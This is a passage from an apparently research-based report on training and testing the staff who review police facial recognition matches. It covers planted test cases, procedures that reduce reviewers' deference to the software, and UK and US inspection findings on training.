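A small collection of photographs contains few of the hardest pairs. The researchers had photographs of 2,087 people, which gives each algorithm about 2.2 million pairs of different people to compare. At a threshold that lets through one false match per million comparisons, only about two of those pairs would pass. To get 59 such pairs, a force would need roughly 59 million comparisons, which requires photographs of about 11,000 people.

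Most large custody databases contain enough people to supply false matches for a test, but some people appear in them more than once. When two records under different names produce an exceptionally high score, they may belong to one person who gave a false name. Somebody would have to confirm with fingerprints that the records belong to two people before using them as a false match. Otherwise the test could mark a reviewer wrong for correctly saying that both photos show the same person.

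To plant a test case for reviewers of candidate lists, the force could choose a person in the database, remove every photograph of them and search with another picture of them. Every candidate would then be wrong, so the correct answer would be "no match". The system must reveal that the case was planted as soon as the reviewer answers, before a name reaches an investigator or an officer approaches somebody in the street.

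Planted cases would also make errors less rare, but probably not common enough to keep reviewers alert. In experiments by Weatherford and colleagues, people missed mismatches even when these made up 10% of the pairs, and one planted error in 20 reviews is only 5%. A higher rate would give reviewers more practice, but it would take up more of their time and could make them suspicious of genuine matches.

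### A programme for each role

Staff who make different decisions need different training. The table below sets out a possible programme and labels the basis for each element. "Faces" means that researchers have tested the element, or something close to it, in face matching. "Other fields" means that they have tested it elsewhere. "Recommended" means that it rests on expert advice or on reasoning from the evidence. The tests did not always find a benefit.

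| Role | Must know | Must practise | Must pass a test in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search operator | How cropping and settings change the candidate list (recommended) | Turning down images that are too poor to search (recommended) | Choosing and preparing images from old cases with known answers (recommended) |
| Facial reviewer | The software's overall accuracy (faces); where it makes most errors (recommended) | False matches from the software in use (other fields); rare errors with feedback (faces); poor images and lists without the right person (recommended) | Face matching, before appointment (faces); planted cases at work (recommended) |
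| Facial examiner | Why large searches find close lookalikes (recommended) | Working through comparisons with a more accurate colleague (faces) | Hard pairs from the software, including some that nobody can settle (recommended) |
| Investigator | Why a likeness is not corroboration (recommended) | Cases where the match is wrong but the person's record fits (recommended) | Finding evidence against a match as well as for it (recommended) |
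| Supervisor | How to measure the errors of software and staff together (recommended) | Spotting staff who accept or reject almost everything (recommended) | Running a planted-case test and interpreting the results (recommended) |

One person may hold two of these roles and would then need both kinds of training. The Welsh operators, for example, prepare the image and review the candidates. A force with limited money should probably train its reviewers first, because they see the software's errors first and the evidence for training them is strongest, though much of it comes from studies using simulated spacecraft.

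Exercises should also reflect how often errors occur in each job. An officer responding to live alerts needs to practise spotting one false match after a long run of true ones. An operator searching custody photographs needs to practise on a long run of candidate lists that don't include the right person, followed by one that does. Equal numbers of matches and non-matches are useful at the start of a course, when trainees are learning what to look for, but they are poor preparation for either job.

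Practice in saying "no match" deserves a large share of training time. Operators given a list of 50 candidates are tempted to pick the closest face, and the closest of 50 strangers can look very like the offender. Trainees who have only seen lists that include the offender may learn to do the same. In the passport study, the examiners' advantage came mainly from choosing the wrong person less often, so restraint seems to be one of the most valuable things to teach.

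The three-day course that Towler and colleagues tested did not help trainees with images as poor as those found in casework. More practice on such images may show reviewers how often they are wrong without making them more accurate. It could still be worthwhile if they learn to report that an image cannot support a decision, so the tests should include some pairs for which "cannot tell" is the best answer.

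Investigators do not need to become good at comparing faces, but they should understand how hard it is. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop of researchers, police and officials, includes an array of photographs that can be used as an exercise. The photographs show only two people, but viewers who did not know them saw seven on average. Colleagues of the two could tell at once. An investigator who has just failed this exercise may be less willing to treat her impression of a likeness as a second opinion. Nobody seems to have tested whether any such effect lasts until she assesses a real suspect.

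The workshop's members all agreed that people should qualify as experts only by outperforming others on tasks like those in the job, not through years of service or certificates. They also warned that skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another. A surveillance officer, for example, has to remember faces, while a border officer has to match them. By the same reasoning, reviewers who will see the software's answers on the job should also see them during the test.

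Supervisors need the most technical knowledge. In their evidence to Parliament, White and colleagues say suppliers' figures and standard benchmarks cannot replace tests with an organisation's own images, tools and procedures. These tests should measure the staff as well as the software. Overall accuracy is not enough, because it can hide missed false matches.

### How many planted cases a test needs

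Suppose a police force wants to show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of false matches. A reviewer who misses exactly 5% has a 0.95 chance of catching each planted false match and a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching all n of them. That chance is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. The reviewer must therefore catch 59 planted false matches without a miss before the force can rule out a miss rate of 5% or more with that confidence. If one review in 20 is a planted false match, this takes 1,180 reviews.

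| Miss rate to rule out | Planted false matches, all caught | Reviews needed at one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 280 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 580 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 5,980 |

Requiring a perfect score is harsh, because a reviewer who misses only 1% of false matches has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59. The force could allow one miss if it used 93 planted cases, which would take 1,860 reviews. The same reviewer would pass that test about three times in four.

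The difficulty of the cases matters just as much. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers accepted 21% of the false matches in the strictest band. Someone with that miss rate would have about one chance in a million of catching all 59. Most people might pass a test with easy pairs without being able to catch a real error. If almost nobody passes with realistic cases, the force knows it cannot rely on the human check to meet that standard.

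A reviewer could also pass by answering "no match" every time, so the force has to plant true matches as well and limit how many she may reject. For example, by the same calculation, she would have to recognise all of 14 true matches to show that she misses fewer than 20% of them. The planted cases must look like ordinary work, because a reviewer who can spot them may check them with unusual care.

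Completing 1,180 reviews is manageable in some workplaces but not in others. Australian passport reviewers check about 60 candidate lists a day, so they would reach that number in about 20 working days. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the national database in a year. If a hypothetical ten operators shared those searches equally, each would need about three years to reach 1,180.

A force with so few searches could test its operators in separate sessions, but they would know it was a test and might take more care than usual. It could instead pool the results from planted cases across the whole team, which would show sooner how well the unit performs but not which operator needs help. Either result would apply only to the software and threshold used in the test, so a force that installs a new algorithm would have to repeat the testing with that algorithm's own false matches.

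## Which changes to the review procedure reduce deference?

Deference here means accepting the software's answer when it is wrong. To reduce it, a police force can tell reviewers to judge for themselves, but the software's answer is still on their screens. The force can also change the review procedure, for example by hiding that answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. Such a change may lead reviewers to reject more correct answers and take longer.

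### Showing the software's answer later

People who see an answer before they look at the faces may take it as a starting point and adjust it too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, with plans registered in advance, to test whether a delay helps. People living in Germany compared pairs of men's faces with help from a freely available algorithm that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how many.

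In the first experiment, 80 people saw the algorithm's answer automatically for half of the pairs and only if they pressed a key for the other half. They pressed the key for 27% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same in both halves. When they didn't ask for the answer, they did better on pairs the algorithm had got wrong and worse on pairs it had got right. When they did ask, they followed the answer more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they were unsure and wanted help. Showing the answer only on request may therefore remove the algorithm's influence mainly from cases where the reviewer was already confident.

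In the second experiment, 77 people saw the algorithm's verdict on every pair. The similarity score appeared automatically for half of the pairs and on request for the rest. People requested it for only 13% of the pairs where it was optional. They were less likely to follow the verdict when they requested the score, which suggests that they asked when they already doubted the verdict. They did worse when they requested a score if the verdict was right, but requesting one made no significant difference if the verdict was wrong.

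In the third experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the algorithm's answer on the screen. For another 40, they answered first and saw the algorithm's answer only if it contradicted theirs, after which they could change their minds. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Errors per 1,000 pairs | Answer shown at once | Answer shown only after a disagreement |
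|---|---|---|
| Person rejects a right answer | 56 | 40 |
| Person sees a wrong answer and accepts it | 21 | 9 |
| Person makes the same mistake as the algorithm, so sees no answer | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

Both procedures beat working alone, but the difference between their totals was not statistically significant. The delay reduced deference, because people accepted fewer of the wrong answers they saw. But they also made some of the algorithm's mistakes on their own, and nothing then prompted them to look again. Of the algorithm's 75 wrong answers per 1,000 pairs, 28 went uncorrected under the delayed procedure and 21 under the ordinary one. This difference was statistically significant, although each person encountered only three wrong answers under each procedure.

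A reviewer who makes her own judgement before seeing the software's answer cannot catch more of the software's errors than she would alone. If she makes the same mistake as the software, she gets no warning. If she disagrees with a wrong answer, seeing it can only lead her to abandon a correct judgement, as participants did in 16% of such cases. The procedure raised accuracy by correcting the participants' own mistakes.

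A force could instead treat the reviewer's first answer as final. In this experiment, that would have left 19 of the algorithm's errors uncorrected instead of 28, but participants would have overruled 98 of its correct answers instead of 40. That trade-off might be acceptable before an arrest, but much less so at a busy passport gate.

Delaying the software's result is also harder in a police search than at a gate. The reviewer knows that the software proposed everyone on the candidate list, so the force can hide the scores and the ranking but not the fact that it proposed them.

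### Adding information to the answer

Another approach is to give reviewers more information, in the hope that they will recognise a doubtful answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, in experiments where the algorithm was again right on about 93% of pairs.

In one experiment, 75 people rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definite mismatch" to "definite match". For half of the pairs, they saw a similarity score as well as the algorithm's verdict. The scores raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, but only because people followed more of the right verdicts. When the verdict was wrong, they did slightly worse with a score than without one, although that difference could be due to chance. The scores also made people more certain of their answers.

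The scores could have warned people of errors, since those for the wrong verdicts mostly lay close to the algorithm's threshold, but people did not make good use of them. Even in the later experiments on timing, where participants knew that a score above 60% meant "match", the scores didn't improve their accuracy.

Kokje and colleagues suggest that software could pass only its uncertain cases to a person. This would save time and keep reviewers away from most of the answers they might wrongly overturn. The danger in police searches is that nobody would check the false matches with the highest scores, which are the closest lookalikes.

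Another of the January experiments tested an easier change, altering the accuracy figure on the screen. Ninety-four students read that the algorithm was right 95% of the time, 70% of the time or at an unknown rate, though its real accuracy stayed the same. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three descriptions. They seemed to accept more wrong answers after reading the high figure and reject more right ones after reading the low figure, but these differences were not significant either.

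The remaining experiment varied how often the two faces belonged to different people. Its 78 participants said "match" more readily when mismatches made up 10% or 5% of the pairs, even with the algorithm's help. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but the 10% and 5% conditions contained only four and two mismatched pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on accuracy.

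### Averaging two separate judgements

In all these experiments, a person sees the software's answer and decides how much weight to give it. With averaging, the reviewer instead rates the faces without seeing the software's score, and a computer then combines the rating with the score.

The two judgements first have to be on the same scale. If s is the software's score, and reviewers use a scale from −3 (certainly different) to +3 (certainly the same), then

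rescaled score = 6 × (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) − 3

Suppose the software's scores run from 0.20 to 0.80. A score of 0.70 becomes 6 × 0.50/0.60 − 3, or +2. In the invented example below, an average above zero counts as a match.

| Pair | Truth | Reviewer | Software's score | Rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | −1 | 0.80 | +3 | +1 |
| 2 | Same | +3 | 0.40 | −1 | +1 |
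| 3 | Different | +1 | 0.20 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | Different | −3 | 0.70 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 5 | Different | +2 | 0.70 | +2 | +2 |

The reviewer is wrong on pairs 1, 3 and 5, and the software is wrong on pairs 2, 4 and 5. The average is wrong only on pair 5. Averaging corrects an error when one is wrong and unsure while the other is right and confident, but not when both are wrong. It also gives more weight to people who favour the ends of the scale, as the super-recognisers in the study by Hahn and colleagues did.

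*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested averaging on the same 20 pairs that Hahn and colleagues later analysed. Accuracy again runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement.

| Group | People tested | Median for one person | Median for several people, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 1.0 with four |
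| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 0.93 with two, 0.98 with ten |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 0.98 with two, 1.0 with three |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.94 with seven, 0.97 with ten |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.88 with ten |

The researchers also tested four algorithms, which scored between 0.68 and 0.96. Averaging one examiner with the best algorithm gave a median of 1.0, significantly better than averaging two examiners. An algorithm that scored only 0.76 alone helped an examiner about as much as a second examiner did. A weak algorithm can do this only if it tends to make different mistakes from the examiner. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* gives this explanation some support, reporting that examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms reach similar accuracy in very different ways.

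Averaging also reduced the number of errors that specialists made with high confidence, which are the most dangerous ones in court. But the median of 1.0 came from a test of just 20 pairs, 12 matching and eight non-matching, so the method could still make errors. A score of 1.0 means that every matching pair got a higher rating than every non-matching one. In casework, a laboratory would have to decide in advance how high an average must be to count as a match.

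### When the software would do better alone

Averaging two judgements can do harm if one judge is much less accurate than the other. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two earlier tests to find out how large this gap can be. On both tests, combining judgements helped most when the two judges were about equally accurate, whether both were people or one was an algorithm. The researchers call this the proximal accuracy rule.

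The researchers then compared two policies. The first averaged the software's score with everyone's ratings. The second averaged them only for people whose accuracy was close enough to the software's, and used the software's answer alone for the rest.

| | Test with 84 pairs | Test with 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 184 |
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Averaged with everybody (mean) | 0.962 | 0.944 |
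| Averaged only with people close enough (mean) | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Largest gap allowed | 0.092 | 0.188 |

On the first test, combining the software with a person who scored only 0.855 could still improve on the software's own score of 0.947. But about a quarter of the combinations with individual people did worse than the software alone. On the second test, averaging the software with everybody brought mean accuracy below the software's own.

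Phillips and colleagues set the largest allowed gap to the value that worked best on each test, then measured the benefit on that same test, so the benefit would probably be smaller with new people and new faces. That gap was twice as large on the second test as on the first, so a force could not copy either figure. It would have to test its own staff with its own software, whose errors may be easier or harder for people to catch. The algorithms in these tests date from 2015 and 2017, and as software improves, fewer people will be close enough to its accuracy to add anything.

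Under the second policy, the software decides alone when the reviewer is too weak. For a police force, this removes the human check from a decision that could lead to an arrest. The rule would be more acceptable as a way to choose staff. If averaging a person's ratings with the software's scores makes the results worse, that person should not review matches.

Police searches pose a further problem because, unlike the pairs the researchers prepared in advance, the candidates appear because the software gave them high scores. Adding the same score to the reviewer's rating would partly count the same resemblance twice. Using the score from a second algorithm that played no part in the search might work better, but these studies did not test this. When the 2018 study came out, NIST said that forensic casework did not yet combine examiners and algorithms as the study had.

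### Hiding scores and case details

Averaging works as intended only if the reviewer rates the faces before she sees the software's score. Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing scores from candidate lists altogether and shuffling the candidates. The Towson University experiment with random scores suggests that hiding scores may matter less than hiding facts about the candidates (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*).

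Participants compared an offender's photograph with three innocent candidates. The candidates with the highest and lowest scores differed by about one point on a seven-point scale of rated similarity, yet participants named the three as the offender almost equally often.

In a second task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. People most often picked the candidate with the convictions. The two tasks used different faces and only one offender each, so they can't be compared precisely. Still, the result gives reason to question the Welsh policy that lets operators consider local intelligence while deciding on a match.

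The investigator still needs some of this information. A candidate who was in prison at the time of the robbery did not commit it, even if his face appears to match. The solution is to have the reviewer compare faces and somebody else check the record. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a Dutch fingerprint unit that does something similar. One examiner assesses the quality of a mark and decides how much effort to spend on it, and only that examiner knows the circumstances of the case. The search system shows the others little more than reference numbers, and examiners are not allowed to work on cases from their own region.

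Shuffling the list has a clearer drawback. When the offender is on the list, good software usually puts him first, while a random order could put him anywhere among 50 faces. In the fingerprint experiments, examiners missed more matches on shuffled lists, though the altered scores may have been responsible. Shuffling may add only a modest amount of time, because most police searches don't find anybody, and the reviewer should then look at every candidate anyway.

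### Linear sequential unmasking

Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure that controls the order in which an examiner receives information. In its basic form, which Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, describe, the examiner first studies the trace from the crime scene and records its distinctive features. Only then does she see the suspect's material, and she must document any change to her first analysis. For a face search, the steps might be:

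1. The reviewer sees only the probe image. She records which features are clear, which could be shadows or blur, and whether the image is good enough to use.
2. She sees the candidates' photographs without names, scores or criminal records, and compares them with her notes.
3. She records a decision and says how sure she is.
4. The system reveals the scores. She may change her decision, but the first version stays on file beside her reason for changing it.

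The first step addresses Terry Green's mistake in the Mayfield case, because it would have required him to explain each change he made to his first reading of the mark. *Biased and Biasing* attributes the FBI laboratory's greater emphasis on working in this order partly to the Inspector General's criticism of such circular reasoning.

An expanded version covers other kinds of information too. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, and should never see information their task does not require. For example, a facial reviewer may need to know that a photograph is ten years old, but not that its subject has a conviction for theft.

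Reviewers who record a judgement before seeing the system's score may still change it afterwards. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* reports a study in which people decided how someone with a single gunshot wound had died. Those who started with the autopsy findings often changed their conclusions to fit the circumstances they learned about later, so the order made little difference. The autopsy findings were weak evidence of the manner of death in these cases, and a blurred face may be similarly weak evidence of identity. A reviewer who has written "possibly the same person" could easily change this to "match" after seeing a score of 98. The record would still show that the reviewer became certain only after seeing the score.

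The procedure also takes time, because the reviewer has to describe every probe image, including the many that produce no lead. A force could save some of that time by having a colleague look at the candidates first. Only if one looks promising would a second person, who has not seen the candidate, write a full description of the probe image.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two people must agree on a match, how well this prevents false matches depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches and recognises 70% of true ones, close to the results of Howard and colleagues' volunteers who saw no labels. The force acts only if both say "match".

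| Relation between the two answers | False matches both accept, per 100 | True matches both accept, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 49 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 12 | About 60 |
| Second always copies the first | 20 | 70 |

If each reviewer accepts a share p of the matches and the correlation between their answers is r, both accept a share of p² + r × p(1 − p). With a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer accepts 60% of the false matches that the first has accepted, instead of the 20% expected if their answers were independent. The force therefore pays for two reviewers but gets much less protection than it expects. Even when the reviews are independent, adding the second reviewer raises the share of true matches lost from 30% to 51%.

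Reviewers' answers become correlated most directly when one reviewer knows what the other thinks. Curley and colleagues showed 195 people short videos of someone walking down a corridor, each followed by a photograph of a face. Before some decisions, participants read that a super-recogniser had found a match, or had found none. When the photograph showed the person in the video, those who had read "match" were more accurate, faster and more confident. People with a better memory for faces were no less influenced, though only one participant scored as highly as a typical super-recogniser.

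The influence helped in that case because the statement was true. But a second reviewer who agrees because she was influenced is repeating the first opinion, and her confidence could make an investigator think there are two independent opinions.

The same score can sway two reviewers even if they work separately. If two people like Howard and colleagues' volunteers are otherwise independent, both will accept about 3.6% of false matches without a label (19% of 19%) and 6.3% with the label "same person" (25% of 25%). Close lookalikes also make shared errors more likely. Suppose half of the false matches each fool 5% of reviewers and the other half each fool 35%. Reviewers will accept 20% of false matches on average, but two working separately will both accept about six in 100, rather than the four in 100 expected if all the matches were equally difficult.

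In blind verification, which the Inspector General recommended after the Mayfield case, the second reviewer doesn't know the first reviewer's answer. But if reviewers pass on only the candidates they think are matches, their colleagues can infer the answer even if the form leaves it out, so the force has to mix in candidates whom the first reviewer rejected. The system should also choose the second reviewer, so that nobody can pick a trusted friend or a deferential junior.

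If the force averages two reviewers' ratings, the reviewers should be of similar ability. On the 84-pair test, Phillips and colleagues found that random pairs of people averaged 0.946, while the best set of pairings averaged 0.973. On the 20-pair test, the figures were 0.874 and 0.961. The researchers chose the best pairings using the same results, so a force that paired its staff using earlier tests would probably gain less.

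Discussion between reviewers can still be useful. Phillips and colleagues cite research in which people who discussed each pair gained about as much accuracy as those whose separate ratings were averaged. Reviewers could record their answers separately, which would preserve their initial judgments, and then discuss only their disagreements. A rule that only requires two people, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, is less effective if both start from the same score or one already knows the other's view.

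### What instruction cannot do

Fysh and Bindemann told students to ignore the labels beside the faces, but the labels still swayed them. A procedure can instead keep the label off the screen until the reviewer has recorded an answer. If the system stores each first answer, a supervisor can count how often staff changed their minds after seeing a score or a colleague's opinion. If she plants cases with known answers, she can also count how often staff changed a right answer to a wrong one, which measures deference directly.

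None of the face experiments in this section tested these procedures in live police searches. Volunteers in the timing and format experiments judged one pair of clear photographs at a time, while those in Stewart and Kukucka's study compared three candidates at a time. Phillips and colleagues tested working examiners in 2018, but on 20 prepared pairs over three months. These experiments don't show whether hiding scores, sequential unmasking or blind verification would reduce false matches when an operator has 50 candidates and a poor still from a shop camera. A force could find out by randomly assigning searches to its old and new procedures, planting known false matches in both, and comparing how many get through.

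Live alerts would be the hardest to adapt. The alert reveals the software's answer, and an officer with only moments to decide has little chance to write down an independent judgement or wait for a second one.

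## What training do police forces and agencies require, and do their staff receive it?

Police forces usually require training for staff who search a database of faces, but much less often for investigators who act on the results. Published standards, official inspections of British forces and an audit of American federal agencies all show this pattern. These sources show what training organisations require and whether staff received it, but not whether it makes them better at comparing faces.

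### What the standards ask of each role

The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), a body of practitioners and researchers that began with the FBI's support, publishes training guides for reviewers, examiners and assessors. Assessors make quick comparisons, often at a gate or in the street, and FISWG recommends awareness training for them. Reviewers and examiners should train "to competency", which means attending a course and showing that they can do the work. The subjects include the anatomy of the face, the ways cameras and editing change its appearance, methods of comparison, and bias.

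All three roles involve comparing faces, and none covers the investigator who receives a name from a reviewer and has to decide whether to arrest that person. An agency could therefore follow the guides and still leave its investigators untrained.

The FBI requires whoever runs a police search of its photo database to first complete facial recognition training that follows FISWG's guidelines.

British police control access similarly. Only trained and licensed officers can run facial searches on the Police National Database, according to Biometric Update. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes the operator who checks the results as "specially trained", while the investigating officer reviews the match and weighs the evidence as in any other investigation. A licence does not guarantee recent experience with faces either. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy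 and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* explains that users can also search the database for people, objects, places and events, and that facial search has been available since 2013 and was upgraded in 2021. Anyone who trained before the upgrade may have learned on different software.

Officers outside the search unit sometimes do part of the operator's job. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes a system for identifying suspects in theft and similar offences in *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime*. Officers and staff view the footage themselves, choose which images to search, and can crop or enhance them, so they need to know when an image is too poor to use.

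Live facial recognition cameras have spread quickly to police forces with little experience of them. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using them in March 2026. Under the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's guidance, senior officers should consider how they select, train and instruct the people who check alerts. A member of the public quoted that guidance in a request to Greater Manchester Police, *FOI 25.015687.H live facial recognition*, and asked how the force chooses and trains those people. The quoted passage sets no syllabus or minimum number of hours, so two forces could follow it and prepare their staff very differently.

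### What inspectors found in England and Wales

In November 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned HMICFRS to inspect how police use retrospective facial recognition (searches made after an event). In March and April 2026 the inspectors visited the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime, and seven forces: British Transport Police, the Metropolitan Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. Their report, published in November 2026, did not cover live facial recognition cameras or facial recognition apps on officers' phones.

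Existing guidance and training were mostly for operators of the national database. The inspectors found that investigators did not always get the training they needed to understand what the software can and cannot do. Experienced investigators generally understood its limits. Less experienced ones did not always know that a possible match needs corroboration, and they were also more likely to request searches, according to Biometric Update. If so, investigators who misunderstand possible matches receive a disproportionate share of them.

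Some officers acted on that misunderstanding. Investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied on the technology so heavily that it "led to inappropriate investigative action", according to the inspection report as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. This is direct evidence from real police work, which the laboratory experiments could not provide, but it doesn't give a rate, because "a small number" could be a large or tiny share of the cases inspectors examined.

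The inspectors also could not establish with certainty whether bias in the database's algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. This offers little reassurance, because many forces lacked the information to find out and often could not tell how effectively they used the searches or what the searches contributed to investigations. To trace a wrongful arrest to the algorithm, a force would need to know which candidate the software had proposed, what other evidence the investigator had before the arrest, and how the case ended.

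Training has had to keep up with a rapid rise in searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that British police made about 250,000 searches in 2024, more than ten times as many as in 2019. HMICFRS had recommended that forces use the technology more, and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, welcomed the advice. Requests have since passed 300,000 a year.

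Two forces made more than 25,000 search requests each in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. Operators in those smaller forces get little practice. Even if one person handled all of a force's searches, she would need more than a year to do 1,180 reviews, the number in the earlier test with planted false matches.

### Who answered the Home Office survey

The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the national database alongside the inspection. Nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification.

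The 779 respondents made up 13% of eligible users, so about 6,000 people were eligible. If 65% of respondents recalled no recent training, the true share without training could be anywhere from about 8%, if every user who ignored the survey had been trained that year, to about 95%, if none of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot narrow the range unless respondents resembled the users who did not reply. It could understate the share without training, because users who care about the technology may have been more likely to reply and probably know more than their colleagues. It could also overstate that share, because users who were unhappy with their training had a reason to reply.

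A user who doesn't recall any training in the past year might still have taken a thorough course three years earlier, or have forgotten a short online one. Nobody knows how often reviewers need a refresher.

The answers about evidence are more worrying, because the rule is simple and requires no skill with faces. But the published figure combines officers who were wrong with officers who were unsure. An officer who wrongly believes that a match is proof has no reason to ask a colleague before making an arrest, as an unsure officer might.

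All 779 respondents had access to the database, and most of the training is for people with access. The survey therefore could not measure what investigators know if they lack access and receive matches from somebody else. They may well know less, and the inspectors' visits suggest that some do.

### Checking whether staff follow the rules

National rules require each force to audit 1% of its facial search records. These audits could reveal whether staff apply their training, but few forces could show that they had done them, according to NPCC figures cited in the inspection report.

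| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than 1% | 10 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |

The figures add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales, so apparently only 12 forces had clearly checked enough records. Some of the 22 forces with missing or incomplete returns may have done the checks without reporting them properly.

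Checking 1% of search records is also too little for a small force. Suppose an officer acts without corroboration after one search in 100. A force with 25,000 searches would check 250 records and have about a 92% chance of finding at least one such case, but a force with 1,000 searches would check ten and have about a 10% chance. The smaller force would need to check about a quarter of its records to have a 95% chance. The auditor would also have to follow each search through to what the investigator did next, because the search record may end when the operator passes on a name.

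### The regulator's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has separately audited police use of facial recognition. It started with South Wales and Gwent, and ICO (2025) lists staff training among the safeguards it assessed there. It then audited Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*, published in August 2026, summarises all five audits. The ICO counts five forces, but South Wales and Gwent are separate forces that it audited together. Its audit of the Metropolitan Police was still to come.

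The forces had agreed to the audits, in which the ICO reviewed policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. The areas it listed as needing urgent attention included senior oversight, accountability, training for staff who use facial recognition, and making sure those staff understand their roles. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the forces accepted 93 of the ICO's 107 recommendations in full and 14 in part.

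Forces generally complied better with data protection law when they used live cameras than when they searched stored images. In Greater Manchester, the ICO had "reasonable" assurance about live recognition but only "limited" assurance about retrospective searches, because the force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined the roles of the people involved, which makes it hard to train them. One likely reason is that a live deployment is a planned operation with a team and a commander, while any investigator with a picture of a suspect may ask for a retrospective search.

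Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the ICO's audit of Leicestershire Police recommended technical training for the force's data protection and privacy staff. The training standards don't cover these staff, who help to assess a system's risks and so need to understand what its error figures measure. Essex Police, for example, reported one false match in 383,000 scans, which somebody without technical training could mistake for the chance that an alert is wrong. Essex later paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

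The audits are good evidence of whether forces have policies, records and defined responsibilities, but weaker evidence of how well staff check matches. The ICO rated West Yorkshire "reasonable" for both kinds of search but did not test whether the force's reviewers could reject a close lookalike.

Computer Weekly reports that a review by Scotland's Biometrics Commissioner recommended that Police Scotland analyse the training needs of all officers and staff who regularly work with retrospective searches, and write a specific policy for them. The analysis is a sensible first step, but limiting it to people who do this work regularly may exclude most investigators, because Police Scotland gets so few leads from the national database that an individual detective might go years without receiving one.

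### What has to change by the end of 2027

HMICFRS made 16 recommendations. The table below lists the main ones that Biometric Update reports.

| Deadline | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | College of Policing | Review the training of database users and include guidance in national training for investigators |
| 30 June 2027 | All forces | Have a local policy on retrospective searches |
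| 30 June 2027 | NPCC | Set rules for telling the public about the technology |
| 30 June 2027 | Home Office | Consider new legislation and require a statutory code of practice |
| End of 2027 | NPCC | Decide what information forces must collect about their searches and the results |
| End of 2027 | Government | Set up independent oversight of all police facial recognition |
| End of 2027 | Home Office | Introduce a national facial recognition system, with mandatory training |

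Officials should also carry out more assessments of the risks to personal data and review the rules on auditing searches by the June deadline. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the national database, told LBC that work had already begun in the areas the inspectors highlighted, and that the NPCC was helping forces strengthen training and oversight.

The recommendations are to review database users' existing courses and to include guidance in investigators' general training. Guidance may be enough to teach the rule on corroboration, but an investigator who hears it once as a trainee and receives her first match two years later could easily forget it. New trainees would also benefit before the thousands of investigators who have already qualified, unless forces add the guidance to later training.

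The Home Office has selected an algorithm from another supplier, Idemia, for the new national system. If the College revises its courses by June around the current software's errors, it may have to revise them again by December, although the lessons on corroboration would still apply.

### Untrained users in American federal agencies

*Facial Recognition Services*, a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. All seven had started using facial recognition services from outside suppliers without requiring any training for the staff who ran the searches. Six of them ran about 60,000 searches in total while they had no training requirement. By April 2023, only two of the seven had introduced one.

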